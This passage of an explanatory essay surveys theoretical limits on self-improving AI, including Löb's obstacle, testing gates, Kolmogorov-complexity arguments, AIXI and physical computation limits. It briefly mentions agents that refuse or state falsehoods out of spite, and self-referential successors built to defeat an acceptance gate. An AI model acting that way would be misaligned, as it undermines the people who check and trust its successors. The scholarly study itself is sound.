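One very strong assumption is that the agents know every logical consequence of what they know. Chess is finite, so its rules imply the best move in every position. An agent that knew the rules and all their consequences would play perfectly, and no chess program could teach it anything. Given this definition of knowledge, it is hardly surprising that a child can't know much that its parent doesn't.

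Alexander grants that the child could be better than the parent at solving problems in practice, and so much faster that the parent could never feasibly simulate it. He insists that this doesn't break the proof, because the parent only has to reason about the child's code, not run it. That is correct, but it also shows that the theorem has little to do with what Good and Chalmers had in mind. A machine that solved in a day what would take its builder a million years would far surpass its builder, regardless of what each would know given unlimited time.

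Alexander compares his idealization to a frictionless plane in physics. To connect it with machines that act in the world, he imagines ordering an agent to do nothing but state facts, and then cutting off all its senses. He admits that some agents might refuse, go silent or state falsehoods out of spite, and that the method is of little use for studying them.

The proof also makes the doubtful assumption that the parent knows its child is truthful. Alexander argues that anyone designing a highly intelligent machine would make sure that it had no false mathematical beliefs. But a designer can try to build a truthful machine without knowing whether the attempt succeeded. A company that trains a neural network has its complete code but still can't be sure that the network's statements are true. If the parent only thinks the child is very likely to be truthful, the third step of the proof fails,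 because one false entry on the list could mean that P isn't an ordinal-naming program.

The logician William Reinhardt showed in 1985 that an idealized machine can't know both its own code and its own truthfulness. A machine that knows its own code can print an exact copy of itself, but it can't know that the copy is truthful. So an endless chain of identical copies doesn't contradict the theorem. The chain also shows that a machine can build a successor with the same score as its own if it gives up knowing that the successor is truthful.

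A child can also learn things after its parent has built it. Alexander replies that the child will have made only finitely many observations by any given date, so we could give them to the parent before comparing the two. This compares the child with a better-informed parent, and a parent without those observations might well know less than its child.

The loophole Alexander stresses is collaboration. Suppose two machines each write half of a child's code and keep their half secret, but trust each other. Neither knows the child's full code, so the theorem doesn't apply to either, and the child might score higher than both. But if a single ancestor built both parents and could work out the child's code and truthfulness from theirs, the child would still score lower than that ancestor.

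Large teams build modern AI systems, and usually no member knows all of the code, so the assumption of a lone creator already fails for human creators. Alexander suggests, in what he calls speculation, that researchers who want robust AI might build many different kinds so that these systems can create new ones together, while people worried about losing control might prefer to limit the variety. Even where the theorem doesn't apply, the child will not necessarily be smarter. Alexander concludes that the intelligence explosion, "if not ruled out, is at least not a foregone conclusion".

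### Löb's obstacle

A related difficulty affects any machine that acts only when it can prove the action is safe. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes an agent that creates a similar or slightly better agent, which does the same in turn, like a pattern of tiles. Each agent needs some reason to trust the next, a problem Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied in 2013 in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*.

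Suppose the machine acts only on what it can prove in some formal system, a fixed set of axioms and rules of reasoning, and is designing a more intelligent successor that will do the same. The machine can't check each of the successor's actions in advance, since a successor whose every move it could foresee would be of little use. It needs a general guarantee that any action the successor proves safe really is safe. Because both use the same system, the machine has to prove that its own system can be trusted.

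The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if a formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic proves the sentence "if this system can prove S, then S is true", it can already prove S itself. A system that proved this sentence for every S could therefore prove every S, including "0 = 1", and would be inconsistent. So a consistent system of this kind can't prove that everything it proves is true.

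The machine can still trust a successor that uses a weaker system. Suppose system 0 is ordinary arithmetic, and each later system is the previous one plus an axiom that the previous one can be trusted. A machine that uses system 10 can approve a successor that uses system 9, which can approve one that uses system 8. After ten generations the successor uses system 0, and any successor it approves in this way must use a still weaker system.

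This resembles Alexander's theorem, but the two results are independent. Löb's theorem depends on sentences that refer to their own provability. Alexander leaves the usual symbols of arithmetic out of his agents' language to emphasize that his proof doesn't use this kind of self-reference.

Logicians have found ways around Löb's obstacle, but none is entirely satisfying. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two constructions of an endless sequence of agents in which each can prove that it is justified in activating the next, and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power. The paper calls these constructions "clever" but says that they have "a nonstandard flavor". It also describes a simpler solution, which is to forbid the successor to act, so that it only searches for proofs and the original machine decides what to do with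 them. This makes the problem tractable, but the original machine has to stay in charge of everything its successors discover.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces the obstacle to three common assumptions about an agent's knowledge or belief: the agent draws the logical consequences of what it knows, it knows that it knows something whenever it does, and it knows everything its logic can prove. Together with sentences that refer to the agent's own knowledge, these assumptions lead to Löb's theorem and make several standard logics of knowledge inconsistent. The paper proposes two weaker logics that avoid the problem. No real person or machine satisfies all three assumptions perfectly, so the obstacle is partly a result of idealizing the agent.

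A machine that demands proof can also get stuck in the "procrastination paradox", which Yampolskiy describes in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*. If the machine can show that it will make an improvement later, and that later is just as good as now, it has no reason to make the improvement today. The same reasoning applies tomorrow, so the machine might put it off forever.

### Testing instead of proving

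Löb's obstacle stops only a machine that requires proof. People fly a new aircraft after testing it and accepting some risk, without first proving from the axioms of arithmetic that it is safe.

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, according to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025). Such an agent can be 99.9% confident in its successor without proving anything about it. Armstrong didn't show that a chain of these agents would trust one another. *Understanding Trust* sketches some first results of that kind for agents that choose whatever has the best expected outcome.

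Yampolskiy distinguishes two ways for a program to find improvements. The first is to search all possible programs for one it can prove is better. One example is the Gödel machine, designed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. Yampolskiy says this method is optimal in theory but computationally infeasible. The second is to engineer a replacement and test it, as a scientist would. A later system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, accepts changes to its code based on test results rather than proofs.

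Testing also has limits. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) considers a "gate", a program that examines each proposed successor and always decides whether to accept it. The paper proves that no gate can accept every real improvement and nothing else if the proposed successors can refer to the gate. Suppose a proposed successor contains a copy of the gate and runs it on its own code. The successor then performs badly if the copy accepts it and well if the copy rejects it, so the gate's decision is wrong either way.

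The paper finds that the guarantees hold again if there are finitely many proposals and a limit on how long the gate evaluates each one. The gate can then run every candidate up to the limit and compare the results. But the guarantee covers only behavior within the limit, and a chain that is supposed to go on forever will eventually exceed it.

Perverse candidates of this kind show that no gate is perfect, but they don't show that gates are useless. The same is true of Rice's theorem, which Yampolskiy also cites. It implies that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it has a given interesting kind of behaviour, such as being very intelligent. Yampolskiy acknowledges that a designer doesn't work with arbitrary programs. A designer can choose programs that are easy to check and discard the rest.

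He also worries that nobody knows how to test for intelligence above the highest human levels, so a machine might be unable to recognize a successor smarter than itself. This is a problem for tests of judgment, where a weak examiner can't tell a brilliant answer from a plausible one. It is much less serious when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. A machine that can't find the two prime factors of a huge number can still check its successor's answer by multiplying them. It can also time two programs that do the same job to see which is faster.

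The main drawback of testing is that mistakes can build up. Yampolskiy compares them to mutations that do no harm at first but eventually cause a breakdown. If each new machine has a 0.1% chance of a serious flaw that the tests miss, a chain of 1,000 generations has only about a 37% chance of avoiding one. If the risk never falls, an endless chain is certain to produce a flawed machine at some point. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves at every step, the total risk never exceeds 2%, even over infinitely many generations. An endless chain can therefore rely on testing only if its tests keep getting better, although a flaw needn't end the chain if a later machine finds and repairs it.

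### If it could build one, wouldn't it already be one?

Yampolskiy also gives a short proof that intentional self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program can't solve a certain problem, but then rewrites its own code and solves the problem. The original program did the rewriting, so the rewriting was part of its way of solving the problem. The original program could therefore solve the problem after all, which is a contradiction. More informally, an agent that can produce a more intelligent agent is already as capable as the agent it produces.

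If everything a program's successors do counts as its own work, no successor can do more than the program could eventually do. But when people call one agent more capable than another, they usually also consider how quickly it works. Suppose a programmer would need 10,000 hours to do a calculation by hand, but can write a program in 10 hours that does it in one. In a sense, the programmer could do the calculation in 11 hours all along. But the program itself needs only one hour, and can start on the next calculation at once. *Complexity and Intelligence*, a reply to several arguments of this kind, compares crediting a program with its successors' work to saying that Einstein's mother must have been one heck of a physicist.

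Yampolskiy also worries that a mind may never be simple enough to understand itself. A squirrel can't understand a squirrel's brain, and a more complicated machine might need exponentially more intelligence to understand its own design. He adds that a machine would need all its memory to hold a model of itself, leaving no room for the results. But a designer rarely needs a complete running model. In von Neumann's scheme, a machine copies its own description without interpreting it, and engineers routinely improve one part of a system while treating the rest as a black box. The worry is more plausible for changes that affect the whole design at once.

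### The argument from information

A different argument holds that a program can't create information. The usual measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, because a one-line program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses has a complexity of about a million bits, because there is almost certainly no description much shorter than the record itself.

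*Is there a model for RSI?*, a message that started a discussion on the SL4 mailing list in 2008, lists among the arguments against recursive self-improvement that a machine can't output a machine of greater complexity. Peter de Blanc answered with a proof that this isn't strictly true, which McCabe (2008) quotes and accepts in *Re: Is there a model for RSI?*. De Blanc imagines a machine that prints a copy of itself with a model number one higher. Each copy does the same, so the series contains infinitely many different machines. Only finitely many machines are as simple as the first one or simpler, because there are only finitely many short programs, so some copy must be more complex than the first machine. The earliest such copy comes from a machine that is no more complex than the first, so that machine has produced something more complex than itself.

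However, the increase is tiny. The computer scientist Matt Mahoney worked out its size in a formal model of self-improvement, which Yampolskiy summarizes. In the model, a goal is a rule that scores each output. A self-improving program prints a better program, which prints a better one, and so on forever. Mahoney proved that the complexity of the nth program grows only in proportion to the logarithm of n.

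Anyone who has the first program in a closed chain can recover the nth by running the chain for n steps. The only extra information they need is the number n, which takes about log₂ n binary digits (bits) to write down, or about 20 bits for the millionth program and 30 for the billionth. If the chain had produced a new generation every second since the Big Bang, its latest machine would therefore contain only about 59 bits more than the first, roughly as much as seven typed characters. Yampolskiy concludes that very little gain in knowledge would be possible in practice.

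### Counting needs very little information

That conclusion doesn't follow, and the counting numbers are again a counterexample. A one-line program can print 1, 2, 3 and so on forever. Its nth output contains about log₂ n bits, as Mahoney's result requires, but the outputs eventually exceed any finite number. Another one-line program prints the much faster-growing sequence 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Its thousandth output is a 1 followed by a thousand zeros, but someone who has the program needs only about ten more bits to identify that output.

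Successive programs can improve in ability as well as in the size of the numbers they contain. In Hibbard's prediction game, the predictor for each level is the same short program with a different number in it, so the predictor for level n needs only about log₂ n extra bits. If each predictor also contains de Blanc's copying routine, it can print the predictor for the next level, and the scores eventually pass every finite level. This proves that a program can keep producing better programs forever without outside information, though these programs improve at only one game and each uses more computing time than the last.

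McCabe makes the same point with computers. A billion PCs have a Kolmogorov complexity not much greater than that of one PC, yet they can do much more. Nor is complexity desirable in itself. *Complexity and Intelligence* notes that random noise has the highest complexity, so a machine could raise its own complexity by filling its memory with coin tosses. The essay also suggests that a program containing only the laws of physics, perhaps 500 bits long, could in principle simulate the whole universe, including every civilization in it.

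The information argument doesn't account for running time. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, a later discussion, accepts that a program can't print another program whose complexity exceeds its own by more than a constant. But programs could still find faster programs that reach the same conclusions, and most people would call that self-improvement. A comment in the discussion adds that a machine may be able to simulate any machine it can build, but the machine it builds might run much faster than the simulation.

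### Programs that outplay their authors

Some game-playing programs surpass the people who made them. In the 1950s, Arthur Samuel wrote a checkers program that learned to play better than he did. More recently, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules of Go and became stronger than any human player by playing against itself. Its programmers couldn't have coded its best moves because they didn't know them.

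The program received no information about Go from outside during this training. Apart from random numbers, everything it learned was already implied by the rules and the learning method, but working out what the rules imply takes an enormous amount of computation. The rules also determine who has won, so each game gave the program feedback. It could therefore keep whatever helped it win, without needing a stronger player to teach it.

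These programs are counterexamples to the claim that a maker must already have every skill its product has, but they don't show that the product will be a better maker. AlphaGo Zero can't design Go programs, so it can't produce a successor. Go is also unusually easy to learn through self-play, because a computer can play a full game in seconds and be certain of the result. A machine testing whether a new AI design is better may have to train it for months and then judge its work on tasks that have no agreed score.

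### What a closed system cannot do

The information argument does set a limit for one kind of problem, deciding whether programs will eventually stop. No program can do this for every program. A given program might do it for all programs up to some length, but *Complexity and Intelligence* explains that this length can't exceed the deciding program's own complexity by more than a small constant. Because the nth machine in a closed chain contains only about log₂ n more bits than the first, raising this limit by 100 bits would take roughly 2¹⁰⁰ generations, a 31-digit number.

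In principle this limit keeps rising, but so slowly that it would be fixed in practice. The essay accepts that a self-improving mind without outside input could never work out, for example, the longest time a machine with 100 internal states can run before it stops. But it predicts that real programs would fall far short of the limit anyway, and that a mind could become almost unimaginably powerful without exceeding it.

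Looking at the outside world wouldn't help much with this problem, since a machine would need some reason to believe that what it saw was the right answer. Outside information matters a great deal for most other purposes, and real AI systems have plenty of it, but Mahoney deliberately excluded it. *Re: A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008) quotes a message in which he proposed defining recursive self-improvement as improvement that uses only the information available at the start. He therefore didn't count machine learning, human education or evolution.

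On that definition, a machine that ran experiments, read new research or trained its successor on fresh data wouldn't be improving itself recursively, and the logarithmic limit wouldn't apply to it. *Is there a model for RSI?* illustrates how large the difference can be with its estimate that human genes contain about ten million bits of information, while the brains they build can learn about a billion.

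## Is there a most intelligent possible machine?

For a simple enough task, such as noughts and crosses, there is a best possible machine, and it needn't be very intelligent. For intelligence in general, theorists have defined an ideal agent that nothing can outscore, but no computer program can be that agent. For every actual program there is a better one, unless something limits the size of programs.

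### Games with a perfect player

Perfect play exists in any game that must end and involves no chance or hidden information. In principle, one can find it by working backwards from the finished positions. A position is won if some move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and lost if every move leaves the opponent in a won one.

Researchers have done this for some games much larger than noughts and crosses. James Allen and Victor Allis independently solved Connect Four in 1988 and found that the first player can always win. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team completed a proof, begun in 1989, that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Researchers have solved chess only for positions with seven or fewer pieces, and Go only on small boards. Hutter thinks the universe might contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player.

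Perfect play guarantees the best result against a perfect opponent, but not necessarily against every opponent. In noughts and crosses, opening in the centre and opening in a corner both secure a draw. But seven of the eight replies to the corner opening lose, compared with four of the eight to the centre, so the corner is better against someone who moves at random. Even in this tiny game, which player is best can depend on the opponents one expects to meet.

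Most problems, unlike board games, have unknown rules. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) points out that unlimited computing power would make chess and Go trivial, but how it would help someone drive a car or babysit a nephew is much less obvious. Those tasks require a machine to learn how its surroundings work.

### A score that covers every environment

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter designed their measure for this more general problem. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything the agent can interact with in rounds, such as a game, a puzzle or a simulated world. In each round the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The rewards in any one environment add up to at most 1.

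The agent's score is

Υ(π) = sum over all computable environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent and V(π, μ) is its expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so the weight is 1/1,024 for a 10-bit program and about a millionth for a 20-bit program.

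One very simple environment gives a reward of 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second and so on, but only if the agent's action differs from its previous one. An agent that can't work out that it should alternate loses a relatively large part of its score. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would get a very low score because it could only play chess, which has a small weight.

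No agent can score more than 1, because it can earn at most 1 in any environment and the weights add up to at most 1. Each weight equals the chance of producing a particular program by tossing a coin for each bit, which for a 10-bit program is 1/1,024. The measure uses a programming language in which no program is the beginning of another, so the same series of tosses can't produce two different programs, and the chances add up to at most 1. The highest possible score is below 1, since in some environments every agent earns nothing.

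### The agent with the highest score

Suppose there were only two environments, each with two buttons and a single reward for the first press. One has a weight of 0.75 and gives a reward of 1 for pressing left. The other has a weight of 0.25 and gives a reward of 1 for pressing right. The agent can't tell them apart before it presses. An agent that presses left scores 0.75, and no agent can do better.

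Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, makes the same kind of calculation over all computable environments. After each round, it rules out the environments that contradict its observations and reweights the rest by how well they predicted those observations. It then considers every possible future and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. AIXI gets the maximum score because it maximizes the sum that defines the score.

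No program can carry out this calculation, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in every case. Leike and Hutter prove that, in general, a program cannot even give provisional answers and keep correcting them until it settles on AIXI's choice. One difficulty is that when two actions have exactly the same expected reward, either would do, but the program may never be able to establish that they are tied. A program of this kind does exist if it only has to find an action that is almost as good as the best, although nobody can tell when it has run for long enough.

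*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that programs can nevertheless come as close to AIXI's score as one likes, under a version of the measure in which later rewards count for less. Suppose each round counts half as much as the one before. After ten rounds, the remaining rounds make up less than a thousandth of the total. A program could therefore store AIXI's first ten moves in a table and make any moves afterwards. If the environment can send four different signals in each round, the table needs 349,525 entries. A table for twenty rounds needs about 370 billion entries and brings the score within a millionth of AIXI's.

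These programs exist, because any finite table can be written into a program. But nobody has a general method for filling in such a table, so this doesn't give us a way to build an intelligent machine. If the agent's life has no fixed end, none of these programs reaches AIXI's score, though for each one there is another that gets closer. If the agent lives for a fixed number of rounds, a program with a large enough table matches AIXI exactly.

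### Would a maximum rule out an explosion?

Hutter accepts that, at face value, the existence of a maximally intelligent agent would make an intelligence explosion impossible. If the world consisted only of noughts and crosses, an explosion clearly couldn't happen, however fast the machines became. In a world of chess, machines could keep getting closer to perfect play. He notes that a change of scale would turn this progress into growth towards infinity, but he doubts that this would be a real explosion.

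However, he doesn't conclude that a bound rules one out. Among machines close to the maximum, a tiny lead might decide which survives or gains power. He compares this to sports in which a split second separates the winner from everyone else, but admits the analogy is weak.

Like Chalmers, he thinks people are probably far below the maximum, so machines could leave us far behind before they levelled off. But he says he can't rule out that people are already close to the best possible at achieving their goals. In that case, machines with enormous computing power would be more intelligent than us but not incomprehensibly so. People could record what the machines did, play it back slowly and understand it.

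We can't tell from a bounded score how far machines could surpass us, because the abilities people care about could rise enormously while the score barely changes. Suppose the shortest program for a universe like ours is 500 bits long. Our universe would then have a weight of less than one part in 10^150, so a machine could go from complete helplessness to complete mastery of our world and add no more than that to its score. *Universal Intelligence* even raises the possibility that people don't score very highly compared with some learning programs, because much of the brain specializes in processing information from human senses.

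### A sequence that defeats any predictor

AIXI shows what an agent could do if it didn't have to be a program. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) examines the limits that apply to programs, using a simpler task. A predictor sees a sequence of 0s and 1s, one symbol at a time, and guesses the next. It learns the sequence if, after some point, it makes no more mistakes. Legg considered only sequences that a program can produce, and let predictors use as much time, memory and data as they needed.

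Even so, for every predictor that is a program, there is a sequence it never learns. The trick that beats predictors in Hibbard's game works here too: run the predictor and always choose the opposite of its guess. Take a predictor that guesses whichever symbol has appeared more often so far, and guesses 0 if they are tied:

| Round | Sequence so far | Guess | Next symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | 1 |
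| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 0 1 | 1 | 0 |

The sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on forever. The pattern is easy to continue, but this predictor gets every symbol wrong. The same construction works against a more sophisticated predictor, though the resulting sequence may look more complicated. A predictor that guesses randomly does no better than a coin toss, because the program that produces the sequence can estimate how likely each guess is and choose the symbol the predictor is less likely to guess.

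This method of proof, called a diagonal argument, doesn't work against an ideal predictor that isn't a program. Solomonoff's theoretical prediction method, the basis of AIXI, learns every sequence that a program can produce. No program can compute that method's next guess, so no program can always do the opposite.

Legg also uses the construction to show that powerful predictors must be complex. The program that generates the defeating sequence needs only the predictor's code and a few instructions for reversing its predictions. A predictor 1,000 bits long therefore fails on some sequence whose program is barely longer than 1,000 bits. So a predictor that learns every sequence with a program of up to 10,000 bits can't itself be much shorter than 10,000 bits. Predictors of roughly that length exist, but they must contain information that no general procedure can compute, such as how many of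 the shorter programs keep producing symbols forever.

This is compatible with Hibbard's ladder, where the same short program with a different number in it is enough for each level, because Hibbard's levels limit computing time, while Legg's limit only the length of the program. Legg shows that one simple predictor can learn every sequence whose nth symbol takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute. For the hundredth symbol, that allows about 10^30 steps. The sequences that require a complex predictor are therefore practically impossible to compute, so failing to learn them would hardly matter to a real machine.

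The diagonal argument matters more in practice when speed is limited. If a predictor takes a second to make each guess, a program needs only slightly more than a second per symbol to defeat it. An opponent with a copy of a machine's code could use the same method against it in any contest where success depends on being unpredictable.

Legg extends his results to agents that act, because an agent seeking rewards has to predict which actions will bring them. He also proves that, above a certain level of complexity, no consistent formal system can prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence up to that level. He estimates the cut-off at around 1,000 bits for reasonable formal systems. Machines that required such a proof before accepting a successor would have to stop improving there, even though better predictors exist.

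### Always a better program, never a best

As in Hibbard's game, we can always write a better predictor. The new predictor guesses the symbols of the sequence that defeated the old one until a guess is wrong, then switches permanently to the old predictor's method. Another sequence defeats the new predictor, so we can repeat the procedure forever, and none of these predictors is the best.

An improvement of this kind may be trivial, since the new predictor might gain only one sequence out of infinitely many. Predictors also can't all be ranked in a single order, as the counting numbers can, because two predictors may each learn a sequence that the other can't. Suppose, for example, that a predictor starts by guessing 0 and then always guesses the opposite of the last symbol. It learns 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, which defeated the majority predictor above, but it fails on 1, 1, 1, 1 and so on,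 which the majority predictor learns easily.

The endless supply of better programs also depends on having no limit on their length. Under any limit, such as 1,000 bits, there are only finitely many programs, so if we rank them by which sequences they learn, at least one has no superior in that group. Whether there is a maximal machine therefore depends partly on whether "possible" includes machines of every finite size or only those that would fit into the universe.

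### The choice of reference computer

Universal intelligence gives simple environments more weight, but how simple an environment is depends on the programming language used to describe it. For example, noughts and crosses would have a very short program in a language with a built-in command for it. Applying the measure therefore requires choosing a reference computer, an idealized machine that can run any program written in its own language.

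For prediction, the choice of reference computer matters little. A program written for one reference computer can run on another with a translator, so Kolmogorov complexity changes by at most a fixed number of bits. The number of mistakes that Solomonoff's method makes on a sequence also changes by at most a constant. Jan Leike explains in his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), that AIXI can have no such guarantee.

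A predictor receives the next symbol whatever it guessed, so the evidence eventually corrects a bad starting assumption, but an agent receives only the results of the actions it takes. If it starts with a strong belief that some action would be disastrous, it may never try that action and so never get the evidence that would correct the belief.

Leike and Hutter turn this into a proof. They pick any behaviour a program could carry out, and construct a reference computer that gives most of the weight to one environment, where an agent that departs from that behaviour never gets any reward again. An agent that conforms never gets evidence that it isn't in this environment. An AIXI built with this computer keeps to the chosen behaviour unless it expects that behaviour to bring almost no reward.

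For example, the chosen behaviour might be to predict only every third symbol of a sequence correctly. AIXI would then be right a third of the time, while someone guessing by coin toss would be right half the time. With another reference computer, an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. An AIXI built for one reference computer can also score close to the minimum when the measure uses another. The two-button example shows how this can happen, since swapping the weights lowers the score of the agent that presses left from 0.75, the highest possible, to 0.25, the lowest.

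Legg and Hutter had acknowledged in *Universal Intelligence* that the choice of reference computer could change which of two agents ranks higher. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines, provided the reference computer was simple. Leike and Hutter agree that the computers in their proofs are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. A definition could require that a short program be able to translate between the computer and some standard one, but someone would still have to choose the standard.

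Part of the theory holds despite the objection. For any fixed reference computer, there is a highest score, and the AIXI built for that computer attains it. If AIXI's life has no fixed end, programs can approach that score without reaching it. Legg's theorem also holds, because changing the computer changes program lengths by at most a constant.

Whether AIXI is the most intelligent agent depends on which reference computer one uses. No agent makes the weights irrelevant by doing at least as well as every other agent in every environment. For any first move an agent makes, some environment gives no reward for that move and the full reward for a different one. Leike and Hutter use such environments to show that no agent, even one that does nothing, has a rival that does at least as well in every environment and better in some.

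Making the agent explore more partly solves this problem. An agent called BayesExp, which sometimes acts only in order to learn, eventually does as well on average as its situation allows, whichever reference computer is used. But it must try actions that, by its own estimates, are probably very harmful or dangerous. It can also meet this standard by falling into a trap where the rewards are terrible and no action can improve them. It does as well as possible from then on, but few people would call it the most intelligent agent.

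### Maximal does not mean all-knowing

Even if everyone agreed on the weights, the best possible agent would sometimes fail. Hutter and Legg's ideal agent scores only 0.75 in the two-button example because thinking can't reveal which environment it is in. *Universal Intelligence* describes a game in which a questioner points to one $10 note after another and asks "Yes or no?". Each "yes" wins the note, so after a few rounds any sensible player says yes every time. The player doesn't know that the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes in the thirteenth round. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and survive, even though yes was the more intelligent choice given what the player knew.

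Ord likewise writes that an optimal reasoner would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. It would still have to do experiments, because facts about the world don't follow from logic alone. It could also lose a game that favours its opponent. In Connect Four, for example, it would always lose if it moved second against a perfect player.

Ord adds that some systems might be too chaotic to predict. In such systems, tiny differences in the starting conditions grow rapidly. Suppose every error in a forecast doubles each day. Forecasting ten days further ahead with the same accuracy would require starting measurements about a thousand times as precise, and forecasting a hundred days further ahead would require about 10^30 times the precision. A better reasoner could make fuller use of its measurements, but it couldn't deduce the digits that its instruments didn't record.

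### Ceilings below the maximum

The limits of intelligence itself are only the highest of the ceilings that Ord thinks could stop an intelligence explosion. He lists five others:

- **Resources.** Even with the best algorithms and hardware, our solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars. If a machine the size of a galaxy would be more intelligent than one that uses a single star, it would take a very long time to build.
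- **Hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may do far less computing with given resources than physics allows.
- **Algorithms.** As mentioned earlier, neural networks may have a much lower ceiling than other kinds of program.
- **Training data.** Existing data leaves out a great deal, especially skills that people can't put into words and knowledge of particular situations. A very intelligent system might have no way to learn some skills from it.
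- **The starting point.** The first AI in the chain may have limitations that stall the process before any of these other ceilings matter.

A chain of self-improving machines stops improving when it reaches a limit that its machines can't raise, even if more intelligent machines are possible. Suppose the best possible machine would score 1,000 on some agreed scale, the best neural network 300, and the best neural network trained on the available data 200. With only that data, the chain levels off at 200. If the machines can collect better data by running experiments, they may get to 300. To go further, they have to invent something better than neural networks, and a machine that scores 300 may or may not be able to do that.

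Ord criticizes discussions that tacitly assume an intelligence explosion would continue to the limits of intelligence, and then treat the resulting machine as omniscient or perfectly rational. Two explosions could end at very different levels of intelligence if only one began with an AI that could find a new method.

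## What limits does physics set?

A machine with finite energy can perform only finitely many operations a second, and if its size is also finite, it can hold only a finite amount of information. A series of ever better machines confined to a fixed region must therefore end. But these limits allow machines enormously more powerful than any that exist today.

### How fast can a kilogram of matter compute?

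In 1962 the mathematician Hans Bremermann conjectured that no computer or living thing can process more than 2 × 10^47 bits a second per gram of its mass. Einstein's formula E = mc² gives the total energy in a mass m. Bremermann interpreted Heisenberg's uncertainty principle to mean that a signal read in time t needs an energy of at least h/t, where h is Planck's constant. Dividing the total energy by h gives a limit of mc²/h bits a second, or about 1.4 × 10^47 for one gram, which he rounded up.

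Critics objected that he had misread the uncertainty principle. The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, relies instead on a theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin. A system with average energy E needs a time of at least πħ/2E to change into a state that a measurement can reliably tell from the old one (ħ is h divided by 2π). A computer with energy E can therefore perform at most

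2E/πħ operations per second.

Lloyd applies this to an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. If it could use all of its mass as energy for computing, it would perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. Splitting the work among many processors doesn't raise the total. With a million processors, each gets a millionth of the energy and runs at a millionth of the speed.

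The ultimate laptop would be a plasma at nearly 600 million degrees, which nobody knows how to control. Lloyd also estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter could perform about 10^40 operations a second if each of its roughly 10^25 atomic nuclei stored a bit. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity makes the limit for the ultimate laptop tighter than Lloyd thought, by a factor of a thousand for parallel computation and a billion for serial computation. Lloyd's figure is best read as an upper limit that machines may never get near.

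### The cost of erasing a bit

Heat sets another limit. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit at temperature T releases at least

k × T × ln 2

of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and ln 2 is about 0.693. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The reason is that the basic laws of physics never let two different states merge into one. If a computer resets a bit to 0 whatever it was before, the information about its old value has to go somewhere, and it ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules. A machine that uses a gigawatt at room temperature can therefore erase at most about 3.5 × 10^29 bits a second.

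A computer can avoid part of this heat by not erasing anything. The usual AND operation takes two bits and returns 1 only if both are 1. When it returns 0, nobody can work out which of three possible inputs it had, so information is lost. A reversible version takes three bits, leaves the first two alone, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up holding the answer, and repeating the operation restores the original bits. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can do every calculation with reversible operations. It can copy out the final answer and then run backwards to clear its working memory, without releasing the minimum heat that erasing would produce.

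Correcting errors limits how fast a computer can run, because getting rid of a faulty bit takes energy. Lloyd calculates that even if the ultimate laptop made only one error in every 10^10 operations, it would need 4 × 10^26 watts, about the output of the Sun. All of that energy would have to leave through the surface of a one-litre box. He concludes that a real machine would have to run well below the maximum speed.

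### Delay in a large machine

Nothing travels faster than light, so a signal takes at least 2R/c to cross a machine of radius R, where c is the speed of light. For Lloyd's laptop, which is 10 centimetres wide, this minimum delay is a third of a nanosecond. In that time each of its bits could change billions of times, so its parts would have to work mostly independently.

A fast nerve signal travels at about 100 metres a second and crosses a 15-centimetre brain in 1.5 milliseconds. Light covers 450 kilometres in the same time, so a machine as wide as a small country could send signals from end to end as quickly as a brain does. Larger machines would have longer delays, since light takes about 0.04 seconds to cross the Earth's diameter, 8 hours to cross the orbit of Neptune and roughly 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. A galaxy-sized machine could store a great deal of knowledge, but its distant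 parts could hardly contribute to the same thought. If designing a successor needed all of those parts, the delay would also set a minimum time between generations.

Squeezing a machine into a smaller space shortens the time signals take to cross it but leaves less room for memory. In the extreme case, a one-kilogram computer becomes a black hole about 10^-27 metres in radius. A signal would cross it in about the time a bit takes to change, but Lloyd finds that it would hold only about 4 × 10^16 bits, compared with 2 × 10^31 in the one-litre version. It would also evaporate within about 10^-19 seconds. To know whether anyone could get an answer out of it, physicists would need a theory of quantum gravity, which they don't yet have.

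### How far away are brains and data centres?

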